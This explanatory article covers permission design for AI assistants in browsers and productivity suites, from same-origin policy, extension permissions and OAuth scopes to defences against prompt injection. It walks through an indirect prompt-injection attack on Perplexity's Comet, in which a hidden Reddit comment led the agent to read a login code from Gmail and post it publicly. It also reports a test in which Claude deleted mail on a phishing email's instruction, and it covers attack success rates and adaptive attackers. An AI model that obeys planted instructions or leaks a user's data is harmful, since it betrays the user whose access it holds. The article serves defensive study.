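# Permission design for AI assistants in browsers and productivity suites

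## How extensions and AI assistants get access to a user's data

An AI assistant in a browser or office suite uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to read web pages, mail or documents for its user. Some assistants only summarise and answer questions, while others can also take actions. The assistant in an agentic browser can navigate, click and type. A suite assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Google Workspace, works inside an office's mail and file programs. Permission design determines what an assistant may read and do, who decides this, and how long the decision lasts.

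An AI assistant has the user's access to private accounts while it reads text that strangers wrote. Anyone who writes a web page, comment or email that the assistant reads has some chance of influencing what it does. Browsers and online services already have ways to limit what software can access, and most proposals for assistants start from those.

### How a browser keeps sites apart

A browser may have a bank account, a mailbox and a page by an unknown author open at once. It tells them apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a page's address. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site have different schemes, so they count as two origins. Barth (2011) admits in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, that origin is a crude unit. For example, if a university hosts every student's pages under one host name, all those pages share an origin.

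Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read the pages of another unless the other site opts in. A page may still send requests to other origins because, as Barth explains, blocking them would stop people from following links. The policy therefore makes private data hard to get, but does much less to stop exfiltration, which is moving that data to a place an attacker can read. Some early browsers tried to prevent exfiltration directly, but this proved hard to implement.

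Site isolation uses the operating system to reinforce the policy. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, renders pages in separate processes, and *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes how each process can be locked to a single site's data. (A "site" here is the scheme plus the registered domain, which is slightly broader than an origin.) A more privileged browser process checks requests from the locked processes, so a page that has taken over its own process still cannot get another site's data just by requesting it. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the protection has been on by default for all sites on desktop computers since Chrome 67. On Android phones with enough memory, it covers only some sites, mainly those where users log in, and Chrome on iOS lacks it.

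These restrictions apply to code that arrives with a web page, but not to the user, who can read a message in one tab and type its contents into another. An assistant that operates the browser in the user's place can do the same.

### What an extension may do

A browser extension is a third-party program that adds a function to the browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, counted 124,094 of them in Chrome's store in February 2023. Many need to work across origins, and Chrome lets them do so by declaration. Every extension carries a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it wants. (The current rules, Manifest V3, also ban code that the extension fetches from elsewhere.)

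An interface permission gives an extension access to a named browser function, such as cookies, browsing history or local storage. Chrome treats some of these permissions as harmless and shows no warning for them. A host permission is more worrying because it gives access to websites, either a single named site or every site on the web. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, an extension with a host permission can request pages from the site, read the addresses and titles of its tabs, insert scripts, watch network traffic and read cookies, though some of these actions also require an interface permission. If the user is logged in to the site, the extension can have nearly as much access to the account as the user does.

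A narrower permission, "activeTab", gives an extension access to the current tab when the user clicks the extension or deliberately invokes it in another way. The access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to a different site. Google's example is a web clipper, an extension that saves pieces of pages. Without activeTab, the clipper would need permanent access to every website to handle an occasional click, and an attacker who compromised it would get the same access. An attacker who compromised a clipper using activeTab would have to wait for the user to invoke it and would then get access only to that tab.

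Extensions can declare optional permissions, which the user grants or refuses while the extension is running. A translation tool might request access to a site only when the user first tries to translate a page there.

Both arrangements are based on the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main concern was limiting damage. A program with little access can do little harm when it fails, and fewer programs need to be inspected after a misuse. The principle is useful here in large part because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how a failure will happen.

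Chromium's *Extension Permissions* distinguishes the permissions an extension has now from those the user has ever granted and not revoked. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, users who installed version 1 don't get a new prompt. When an update asks for more than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But Chrome checks for this by comparing warning messages, so it doesn't ask the user about a new permission that carries no warning. Both behaviors allow a little permission creep, the growth over time in what a piece of software can access.

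Users can also hold back sites that an extension requests. Chrome then works out the extension's access as an intersection:

current access = active ∩ (required ∪ optional) ∩ granted by the user at runtime

"Active" permissions are those currently switched on, and "required" and "optional" are the two lists of permissions in the manifest. An extension gets only the access that it has requested and the user has allowed. For example, if an extension requests only the maps pages of google.com, over encrypted or unencrypted connections, and the user allows all of Google's sites over encrypted connections, the extension can access only the maps pages, and only over encrypted connections.

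### Scopes and tokens

Online services face the same problem without a browser in between. For example, a user may want a printing service to fetch photographs from a photo-sharing site. Giving the printing service the password would open the whole account to it until the user changed the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard alternative. The user logs in to a server trusted by the photo site and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime of access. The printing service presents this token to the photo site and never sees the password. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service can use to get new access tokens when old ones expire, so one approval can last a long time.

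An OAuth scope is a named permission in this arrangement. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of an app that shows a user's recent messages and requests the scope "Mail.Read". The name identifies the kind of data and the operation, but not which messages the app will read or for what purpose.

An app that acts for a signed-in person is also limited to what that person can access. In Microsoft's example, an app with the delegated permission "Files.Read.All" can read every file that a user called Tom can read, including files that colleagues shared with a team he belongs to. An app that has the permission of the same name without a signed-in user can read every file in the organisation. Microsoft also blocks some high-risk permissions for the identities it issues to AI agents, so no one can grant them by consent.

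### Where the assistant sits

An assistant built into a browser is part of the program that enforces the rules on extensions. It needs no manifest, and its limits are the ones its maker chose to build. Vardanyan (2025), who runs a company that makes browser agents, gives two examples in *Building Browser Agents*: Perplexity's Comet, announced in July 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, launched that October with a mode in which ChatGPT carries out tasks across the user's tabs.

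Other assistants are browser extensions. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, for example, works inside the user's existing browser sessions and must declare its permissions like any other extension. The user can see these permissions and deny access to particular sites. This may protect users less than it appears to, though, because an assistant meant to help on any page has a legitimate reason to request access to every page.

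An assistant in a productivity suite gets its access through the user's account. It can open the files and mail that the user can open, but no others. This is a lot of data if the user has spent ten years at a company collecting shared folders.

In all three cases, the assistant fits awkwardly into a system built for apps. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an ordinary app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. An assistant's permissions can be worked out only from the request its user just typed. Their example is a request to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the assistant could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not access the rest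 of GitLab or of the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant needs different permissions, and by then it has already read text from the page that someone else may have planted.

### Prompt injection: the Comet disclosure

Prompt injection is text that an assistant reads as part of some content and mistakes for instructions. Researchers call it indirect when the text comes from a page or document rather than from the user. A language model takes in the user's request and the page as one sequence of words, with no reliable marker of which words it should obey. Designers can't simply forbid the assistant to act on what it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. They compare this to software that loads new code while running. Web browsers do this constantly, and they manage it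 because they can identify where each script came from and confine it. It is hard to establish where an assistant's instructions came from, and the means of confining them are missing or unreliable.

Chaikin and Sahib, two employees of the browser maker Brave, published the best-known demonstration, an attack on Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Brave was developing a competing assistant, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but the demonstration is specific enough to judge on its merits. The attack text was in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. When the user opened the page and clicked the button for a summary, Comet treated the comment as instructions. Without any further action from the user, it looked up the email address in their Perplexity account, caused Perplexity to send a one-time login password, read the password in the user's Gmail, and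 posted both the address and the password as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account.

The attack reached the user's data through their own logged-in sessions and sent it out in a public comment. The browser itself opened Gmail, as it does whenever its user wants to read mail. Same-origin policy didn't prevent this because no script from Reddit ever read Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib call protections of this type "effectively useless" in the circumstances. That is fair for this attack, though the policy still protects against hostile scripts.

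Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw seemed fixed on August 13. Brave published its findings on August 20, then added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. In a follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib called the problem systemic across AI browsers.

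### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program that fails in this way a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and another party tricks it into misusing that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code, and customers could choose where it wrote debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

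Hardy found no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra right. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, present and future. He concluded that the problem arose because the compiler acted for both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given write.

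His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and carries the right to use it in a stated way. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described it as a kind of ticket. In such a system, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the output. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot point the compiler at it, because a file's name alone does not grant access. An OAuth token is partly like a capability because it carries a right, but the app still names the particular message or file separately.

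Comet closely matches the confused deputy pattern. The browser used the user's authority to do what a stranger chose, and it had no way to keep that authority separate from the stranger's instructions. Comet was worse off in one respect, because Hardy's compiler received the file name through an input meant for file names, whereas an assistant can treat any sentence on any page as a command.

### Malicious extensions and misled assistants

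Research on browser extensions is the largest body of evidence on how permissions work in a browser, but it mostly studies problems caused by developers. Hsu and colleagues examined extensions that contain malware, break the store's policies, or have security flaws. The first two groups made up nearly all of their sample, and in both the developer is at fault, through malice or carelessness. Store reviews and install warnings suit that problem because both bear on whether the developer deserves trust.

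Malicious content can hijack an assistant and leak a user's mailbox even when the assistant's developer deserves the user's trust. The "activeTab" permission treats a deliberate click as good evidence of what the user wants, but a deliberate click also set off the attack on Comet.

AI assistants are more like extensions with security flaws than malicious extensions, because a hostile page can turn well-intentioned software against its user. A developer who finds a flaw in an extension's code can fix it. An assistant's weakness is harder to remove because it comes from its readiness to act on text, which is what people want it for. Evidence from extensions about limiting the damage from a compromised program is therefore much more useful for assistants than evidence about spotting bad developers, which helps little.

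### Five views on limiting the assistant's access

1. On the first view, users should decide which sites an assistant may read and act on, and should approve sensitive actions one at a time.
2. Others put the work into the model, and would train it to recognise planted instructions and ignore them.
3. A third camp wants browsers to extend their origin rules to the assistant, so that text from one site cannot direct what it does on another.
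4. Advocates of capabilities would hand the assistant, for each task, tokens that cover only the objects and actions the task needs.
5. The most restrictive position is that an assistant which reads untrusted content should have no access to mail, money or other sensitive accounts in the first place.

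## The case for site permissions and user approval

Browsers and phones usually limit software by asking the user for permission. Under the same model, users would choose which sites or apps an AI assistant may work in, and the assistant would ask for confirmation before a risky step such as a payment.

The main argument for site permissions and user approval is that only the user knows what they want, and what they want changes with every request. Suppose an assistant is about to email a bank statement to a stranger. The email could be part of a rental application the user asked for, or it could be theft. Software that inspects the email will have trouble telling which, but the user can usually tell at a glance.

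User approval can also work after an attacker has fooled the model. Text planted in a page can change what a language model tries to do, but it can't activate an approval button that the browser draws outside the page. The assistant mustn't be able to press that button either. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a similar restriction, which prevents Copilot from touching anything in the Edge browser outside a tab's web content. The browser can then ask the user for approval before a successful prompt injection leaks data.

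The attack on Comet left plenty of room for such questions. If Comet had needed permission for each new site and each message, the user would have seen requests to open Perplexity, open Gmail and post a comment. None of these had anything to do with a summary, and refusing any one of them would have stopped the theft. (A user who had already given Comet lasting access to Gmail would have had one chance fewer.)

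Makers can adopt this permission model now, without waiting for better language models or changes to websites. People who see many prompts may stop reading them, so most makers have added modes that show fewer prompts.

### Site grants in current products

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the browser extension. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action, allow everything on the website, or refuse. An older version of the side panel asks the user to approve a plan that lists the websites Claude will use, and Claude needs new permission for any site outside the plan. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and the user gets only occasional questions. The third mode has neither the questions nor the safety check.

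Copilot in Edge also has three levels, but Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* defines them by site. When Copilot needs to use a site it has no permission for, the user can allow a single action there, always allow the site, or cancel. Users can also keep their own lists of allowed and blocked sites.

OpenAI has retired its Atlas browser. The planned closing date was August 9, 2026, less than a year after launch (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The assistant in Atlas could act on sites where the user was logged in, or run logged out. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the assistant could not download files, install extensions or run code in the browser, and on some sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching.

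OpenAI replaced Atlas with a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app and a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's own computers. The built-in browser needs the user's approval before it uses a new website, unless the user has chosen a looser setting. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the permission choices for the cloud browser.

| Assistant | Asks most | In between | Asks least |
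|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Manually approve: asks before each action | Automatically approve: a safety check reviews each action (default in the newer side panel) | Skip all approvals |
| Copilot in Edge | Strict: asks about every site | Balanced: asks about less common sites (recommended) | Light: works on most sites without asking |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Always ask: asks about every new site (default) | Auto approve: ChatGPT reviews the address and asks if it seems unsafe | Always allow (not recommended) |

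In the middle column, a model rather than the user makes most of the decisions for Claude and ChatGPT, and Microsoft makes most of them for Copilot through its list of popular sites. These settings may be sensible, but the argument that only users know what they want doesn't support them. Claude's newer side panel starts with the setting in this column.

Perplexity added approvals to Comet in November 2025, about three months after Brave published its attack. Comet must get explicit approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data from a page (AlternativeTo, *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls*, 2025). Users can do the task themselves, let Comet do it once, or give it ongoing permission (The Hans India, *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*). They can also block tasks on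 particular sites or turn off all of the assistant's web actions (TestingCatalog, *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*).

Settings like these protect people only if the software enforces them. In November, Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* on a suit over whether Comet's switch for access to browsing history works. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

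Even if the software obeys, deciding what to trust site by site works rather poorly. Anthropic blocks Claude from adult and pirate sites, and Microsoft blocks Copilot from adult and gambling sites. But the attack on Comet used Reddit and Gmail, which belong to none of these categories. Popular sites and mailboxes are full of text by strangers. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to avoid sites with user-generated content from unknown sources, which would rule out much of what they read online.

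Permissions that are reasonable on their own can also be risky together. For example, a user might let an assistant read their mail and post on a forum. With both permissions, the assistant could post private mail publicly. A permission prompt that covers only one site doesn't show this risk. Chrome's "origin sets" are meant to address it by limiting the sites an assistant can use within a task.

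Site permissions have a further weakness when the assistant is an extension, because the browser may not enforce them. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that lets Codex, the company's coding agent, work in the user's logged-in browser. Codex asks before using each new website and every time it wants the browsing history, which the user can't allow permanently. But when the user installs the extension, Chrome may request permission for it to read and change all data on all websites. Chrome therefore enforces only this broad permission, and OpenAI's own software enforces the narrower ones. If that software has a flaw, the broad permission would still let the extension read a site that the user never approved.

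### Fixed checks and model judgments

Some confirmations come from a fixed check, which gives the same result whatever a page contains. Others depend on a model classifying a step as risky. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes both kinds for Gemini, the assistant in Chrome.

Before Gemini opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, Chrome checks the address against a list and asks the user for permission. Because this check is fixed, text planted to manipulate Gemini can't override it, but Chrome won't ask about a bank that is missing from the list.

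Chrome also asks before it signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. This prompt doesn't depend on a model's judgment either, because the browser itself performs the sign-in. But the prompt doesn't appear if the user is already logged in, as in the attack on Comet. Microsoft warns that Copilot, too, is automatically signed in wherever the user is, and suggests deleting cookies or starting a new browser profile to avoid this.

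Chrome's least reliable confirmation covers the steps that can do the most harm, such as purchases and messages. Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for these. The browser can detect a click on a button, but the button might be labeled "Continue" whether it opens the next page of a form or charges a credit card. A model has to infer which it does from a page that an attacker may have partly written.

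Edge also combines fixed restrictions with user approval. In the 2025 preview, Microsoft prevented Copilot from using saved passwords, downloading files, opening other programs, changing settings or granting a site access to the camera while it was in control. Restrictions like these need no judgment and no prompt. In other cases, a second model checks for signs that the assistant has drifted from its task, and the user decides whether to continue. Microsoft's example is a prompt warning that Wikipedia might be unrelated to the task. This check is sensible, but a user who sees many such prompts about harmless sites will learn to click "continue".

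Copilot now asks for the user's attention when it buys something, books a table, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. On banking and email sites, it may ask the user to watch or take over. OpenAI has ChatGPT ask the user to confirm bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to undo, even on a site the user has allowed. Separate approval is useful because a user who lets an assistant visit a shop hasn't necessarily agreed to let it spend money there.

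Anthropic requires explicit permission in every mode for some actions, including granting authorizations and permanently deleting files or messages. It prohibits others altogether, including making purchases, creating accounts and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Completing such instructions is more or less what falling for a prompt injection means, and the prohibition can work only as well as Claude can recognise them.

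These lists can change without any decision by the user. Anthropic prohibited permanent deletion in an earlier version of the guide, but Claude may now do it with permission. Under the current permissions guide, Claude may enter sensitive data into websites with approval, but the current safety article prohibits this. Chrome's check on extension updates wouldn't catch a change to the lists, because the change concerns what Claude may do with access it already has.

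### Suites and workplaces

Suite assistants can mostly open the same files as their user, because they inherit the user's access. This avoids a second set of rules that could contradict what the organisation has already decided about who may read what. It also prevents a junior employee from using the assistant to read the directors' mail.

Administrators can add limits through sensitivity labels, which give a file a marking such as "Confidential" and can encrypt it or restrict its use. In Microsoft 365, a label can let someone view a document but not copy from it, and Copilot then won't summarise the document for that person. Administrators can also write rules that keep files with certain labels out of Copilot's answers. Labels are most useful for files that a person should be able to read but an assistant should not process, though they don't protect sensitive files that nobody has labelled.

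The usual objection is that people in most organisations can open far more than they should. Suppose someone shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, and nobody notices for years. Then an employee asks the assistant what people in the sales team earn, and it finds the spreadsheet. The assistant has followed the access rules. Defenders can fairly reply that the sharing is at fault and the company should correct it, but the clean-up may take a long time, and the assistant can find such files from its first day.

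Over-sharing also makes prompt injection worse. An attacker who steers one employee's assistant can reach whatever that employee can open, including files the employee has never heard of. Because access comes with the account, a request to summarise one email doesn't normally narrow what the assistant can search. Inherited access protects colleagues from each other fairly well, but it protects a user much less from a stranger's email, because the assistant reads that email with all of the user's access.

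Workplace controls on browsing are tighter. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the work version of Copilot in Edge can browse only sites that an administrator has authorised, and the feature is unavailable until at least one site is authorised. Copilot also follows the organisation's existing rules against data loss, and leaves logins and the final step of saving or submitting a form to the user. This version is in preview.

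OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes finer controls, which let administrators set separate rules for access, uploads and downloads at each origin. They can make an ordinary approval expire after one request or one conversation, and no employee's approval can override a block. With Claude, an employee who types a blocked site's address into the built-in browser still sees the page, but Anthropic disables the assistant's tools there. Inherited permissions alone can't give an employee access that the assistant lacks.

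These administrator controls may be the best version of the site-permission model, because an administrator can set the rules in advance, with time to think and without being in the middle of a task, but most people using an assistant at home have no administrator.

### Letting websites set the rules

Website owners might help decide when an assistant should stop and ask. Many now block all automated visitors because they can't tell useful agents from harmful ones. In January, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposed that websites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, listing what agents may do on their pages. The file is modelled on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

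The file can contain three sorts of instruction:

- Resource rules name an action, such as clicking or reading, and the part of the page it applies to. A rule allows or forbids the action, and can add a rate limit or require a human's confirmation. For example, a site might let agents click its "Post" button at most ten times an hour.
- Action guidelines are written in ordinary language, for behavior that no single button captures. A site might require agents that create accounts to add "_bot" to the username, or forbid them to send direct messages to anyone except administrators.
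- Interface references point agents to a version of the service made for programs, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages. One format for this is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools.

Software can enforce the resource rules. The program that passes an agent's clicks to the browser checks each one against the file and blocks any that the site forbids, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library to show that this takes little work. The guidelines are harder to enforce because the model receives them as text, which it may misread or ignore, and the interface references are only advice.

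For private data, the most useful part is probably the option to require confirmation. A website's developers know which click sends a message, while Chrome has to infer it. If Reddit's file required a human to confirm every comment that an agent posts, and Comet obeyed it, Comet would have prompted the user at the last step of the attack, without a model having to judge whether posting was risky.

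However, both the site and the agent have to cooperate. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a malicious agent from ignoring the file. They note that the main search engines respect robots.txt, while companies that scrape data often don't. They expect shops, booking services and research archives to gain from the scheme, since agents bring them business or readers. Sites that depend on advertising, such as Reddit, have less reason to welcome agents.

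OpenAI's existing "site tools" are similar to the interface references. They let a website offer ChatGPT functions such as updating a shopping cart, and OpenAI warns that they bring new risks of prompt injection and exfiltration. A hostile site could also plant instructions in the ordinary-language guidelines, so Marro and colleagues tell developers to treat the file as untrusted text. An attacker who runs a website also writes its permissions file, and would presumably allow agents to submit anything.

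## The case for models that resist injected instructions

Permissions limit which sites an assistant can use and what kinds of action it can take, but they don't determine whether a particular action is a good idea. Suppose a user lets an assistant buy a kettle for under $50 from one shop, and a seller has planted a fake review there that steers assistants to its own bad kettle. If the assistant buys that kettle, it has stayed within the user's permissions, and the user might even have confirmed the purchase. The best chance of preventing the mistake is for the model to recognize that the review is fake.

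Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes a company test in which Claude, while processing an inbox, read an email supposedly from the user's employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. A site permission wouldn't have prevented this, because permission to manage a mailbox covers deleting mail as well as sorting it, but a confirmation prompt might have. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing and didn't act on it.

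The other big argument for working on the model is that broad access makes an assistant useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that narrowing an agent's scope can make it less usable. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* gives the example of a daily job that updates a calendar from the user's inbox. If permissions expire after every task, the user has to grant them again each morning. A model that could safely read email from strangers would avoid this trade-off and also protect people who never open the settings.

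This argument does not cover the fake review if it just lies about the kettle. A model can learn to ignore orders to AI assistants, but a lie contains no instruction to ignore, so the model needs the same judgment as a careful shopper. Most of the published work is about injected instructions.

### How laboratories build resistance

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Claude reads simulated web pages containing planted instructions, and Anthropic rewards it for identifying and refusing them, even when they look official or urgent. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company keeps a growing library of these attacks, collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library for training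 later models, so this doesn't help the first users who encounter a new kind of attack.

Developers also try to show the model which text it shouldn't trust. Google uses "spotlighting", which Parker describes as directing Gemini to strongly prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page. Some developers alter outside text to make its origin obvious to the model, and some train the model to follow a set order of priority when instructions conflict. These methods make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text easier to recognize, but they still rely on the model to respect it, whereas a browser enforces the same-origin policy regardless of what a script does.

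Classifiers, which are models trained to sort things into categories such as "attack" and "harmless", add another layer. When Claude opens an email or reads a page, a classifier that Anthropic calls a probe checks the content before Claude acts on it. If the probe detects a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to be suspicious and, if necessary, to check with the user. The safety check in Claude's automatic mode is another classifier, which compares each action with the user's original request. It would probably allow the kettle, because the user did ask for one.

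Chrome's classifier checks every page while Gemini is planning its next step, and blocks any action based on content it judges to be a deliberate attack. Parker concedes that it can't flag every attack. Chrome also has a separate model that vets each action without seeing the web content.

Companies attack their own products to find weaknesses before attackers do, a practice called red-teaming. Google starts with attacks written by security researchers, uses language models to produce more, and tries them on Gemini in sandboxed websites. It prioritizes attacks that can reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that can do lasting harm, such as making payments or leaking passwords. Engineers can then see whether a change to the product has raised or lowered the attacks' success rate. In November 2025, however, Anthropic wrote that human researchers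 consistently did better than automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

### Attack success rates in browsers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Anthropic evaluates its own browser products and publishes detailed rates, including some unflattering ones. The August 2025 tests ran in an autonomous mode, without users there to catch mistakes. The attacker in the November tests tried and combined techniques already known to work. For the latest browser test, reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic built 110 scenarios that it kept out of training.

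| Test | Attacks | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios; no number of tries or adaptation reported | Claude for Chrome pilot | 23.6% | 11.2%, with measures including new instructions and blocked sites |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 tries per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4%, with improved content classifiers |
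| 2026, general release of Claude in Chrome | Attacks by professional red-teamers; no number of tries or adaptation reported | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with probes and action classifier |
| September 2026 | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and reused, 10 tries per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0%, with probes and action classifier |

The November rates and those from the general release count only attacks that the model encountered. More recently, Anthropic reported a rate of under 0.08% for its Opus 4.8 configuration, in internal tests that also combine known techniques.

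Claude has clearly improved, but these tests differ too much to treat the rates as a single series. A low rate may reflect weak attacks rather than a strong model, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. In November 2025, attacks on it succeeded 1.4% of the time with the new safeguards. When Anthropic later tried the red-teamers' stronger attacks on the same model, with the best safeguards available that November, 16.7% succeeded. Not all of the difference comes from the attacks, because Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results and turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

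For the same reason, the 0% results are less conclusive than they look. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a 0% attack success rate across 129 scenarios. No attack in Anthropic's original browser test succeeded against Opus 5 either, even without probes, and the company retired that test as too easy. The 3.8% in the table comes from the test that replaced it.

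No attack succeeded in 1,100 tries against Fable 5.1 with safeguards on. If the tries were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, since that rate would give a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Ten tries at the same scenario aren't really independent, so the uncertainty is larger. This estimate also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

In the results without the auto mode safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a switch to an older model. Anthropic runs other classifiers to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and when one of them blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of attempts. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time after a switch and under 1% of the time otherwise. The misuse classifiers appear to have made injected instructions more likely to succeed, though the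 auto mode safeguards blocked all of these attacks.

Newer and more capable models aren't always the most resistant. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.28% in the same test, lower than any of the larger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Resistance also matters in cheaper models, since companies use them for quick, repetitive work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

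The best evidence that model training matters comes from comparing different companies' models. The security firm Gray Swan tested many models on attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, software tools and computer use through a graphical interface. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The figure was 9.2% for the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test, so buyers concerned about security have good reason to consider which model an assistant uses.

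### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. When attacks were tuned to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. A real attacker can also study a defence and change tactics, so tests with a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Anthropic cites this research when it warns about such tests.

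Anthropic's coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking turned on, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts without probes and 0.39% with them. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer, on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. With or without probes, it succeeded at least once in every scenario.

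Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. These are reasonable grounds for not treating 18.21% as a forecast. But anyone can install a popular browser assistant and practise on it in private before attacking someone else's, so real attackers may have more room to adapt than Anthropic assumes.

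The September browser test reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7 without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or the new safeguards. The 0% rate is therefore good evidence that the current product resists old attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who has studied it.

The makers mostly agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. Anthropic called its published rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 a "meaningful risk". OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Parker's stated aim for Chrome is to make attacks difficult and costly. The argument for layered defenses is that each layer stops some attacks the others miss, and the probes did cut the new Shade's success rate against Opus 5 by about four-fifths. The Frontier Model Forum still advises against relying on detection alone and recommends combining classifiers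 with fixed limits on tools and actions that no text in the model's context can override.

### What a 1% rate means over many exposures

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 exposures, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At a rate of 0.08%, it is still about 8% after 100 exposures. At the 11.2% rate of the first Claude for Chrome pilot, it would be about 70% after 10. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that rate "catastrophic" when Anthropic published it, and this calculation supports his judgment.

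This calculation assumes that every exposure is a real attack that the model reads, that all attacks are equally likely to work, and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The first assumption matters most. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, an assistant that read 50 pages a day would take about 55 years to encounter 100 of them. Attacks could accumulate faster in an inbox, because strangers can send as many emails as they like.

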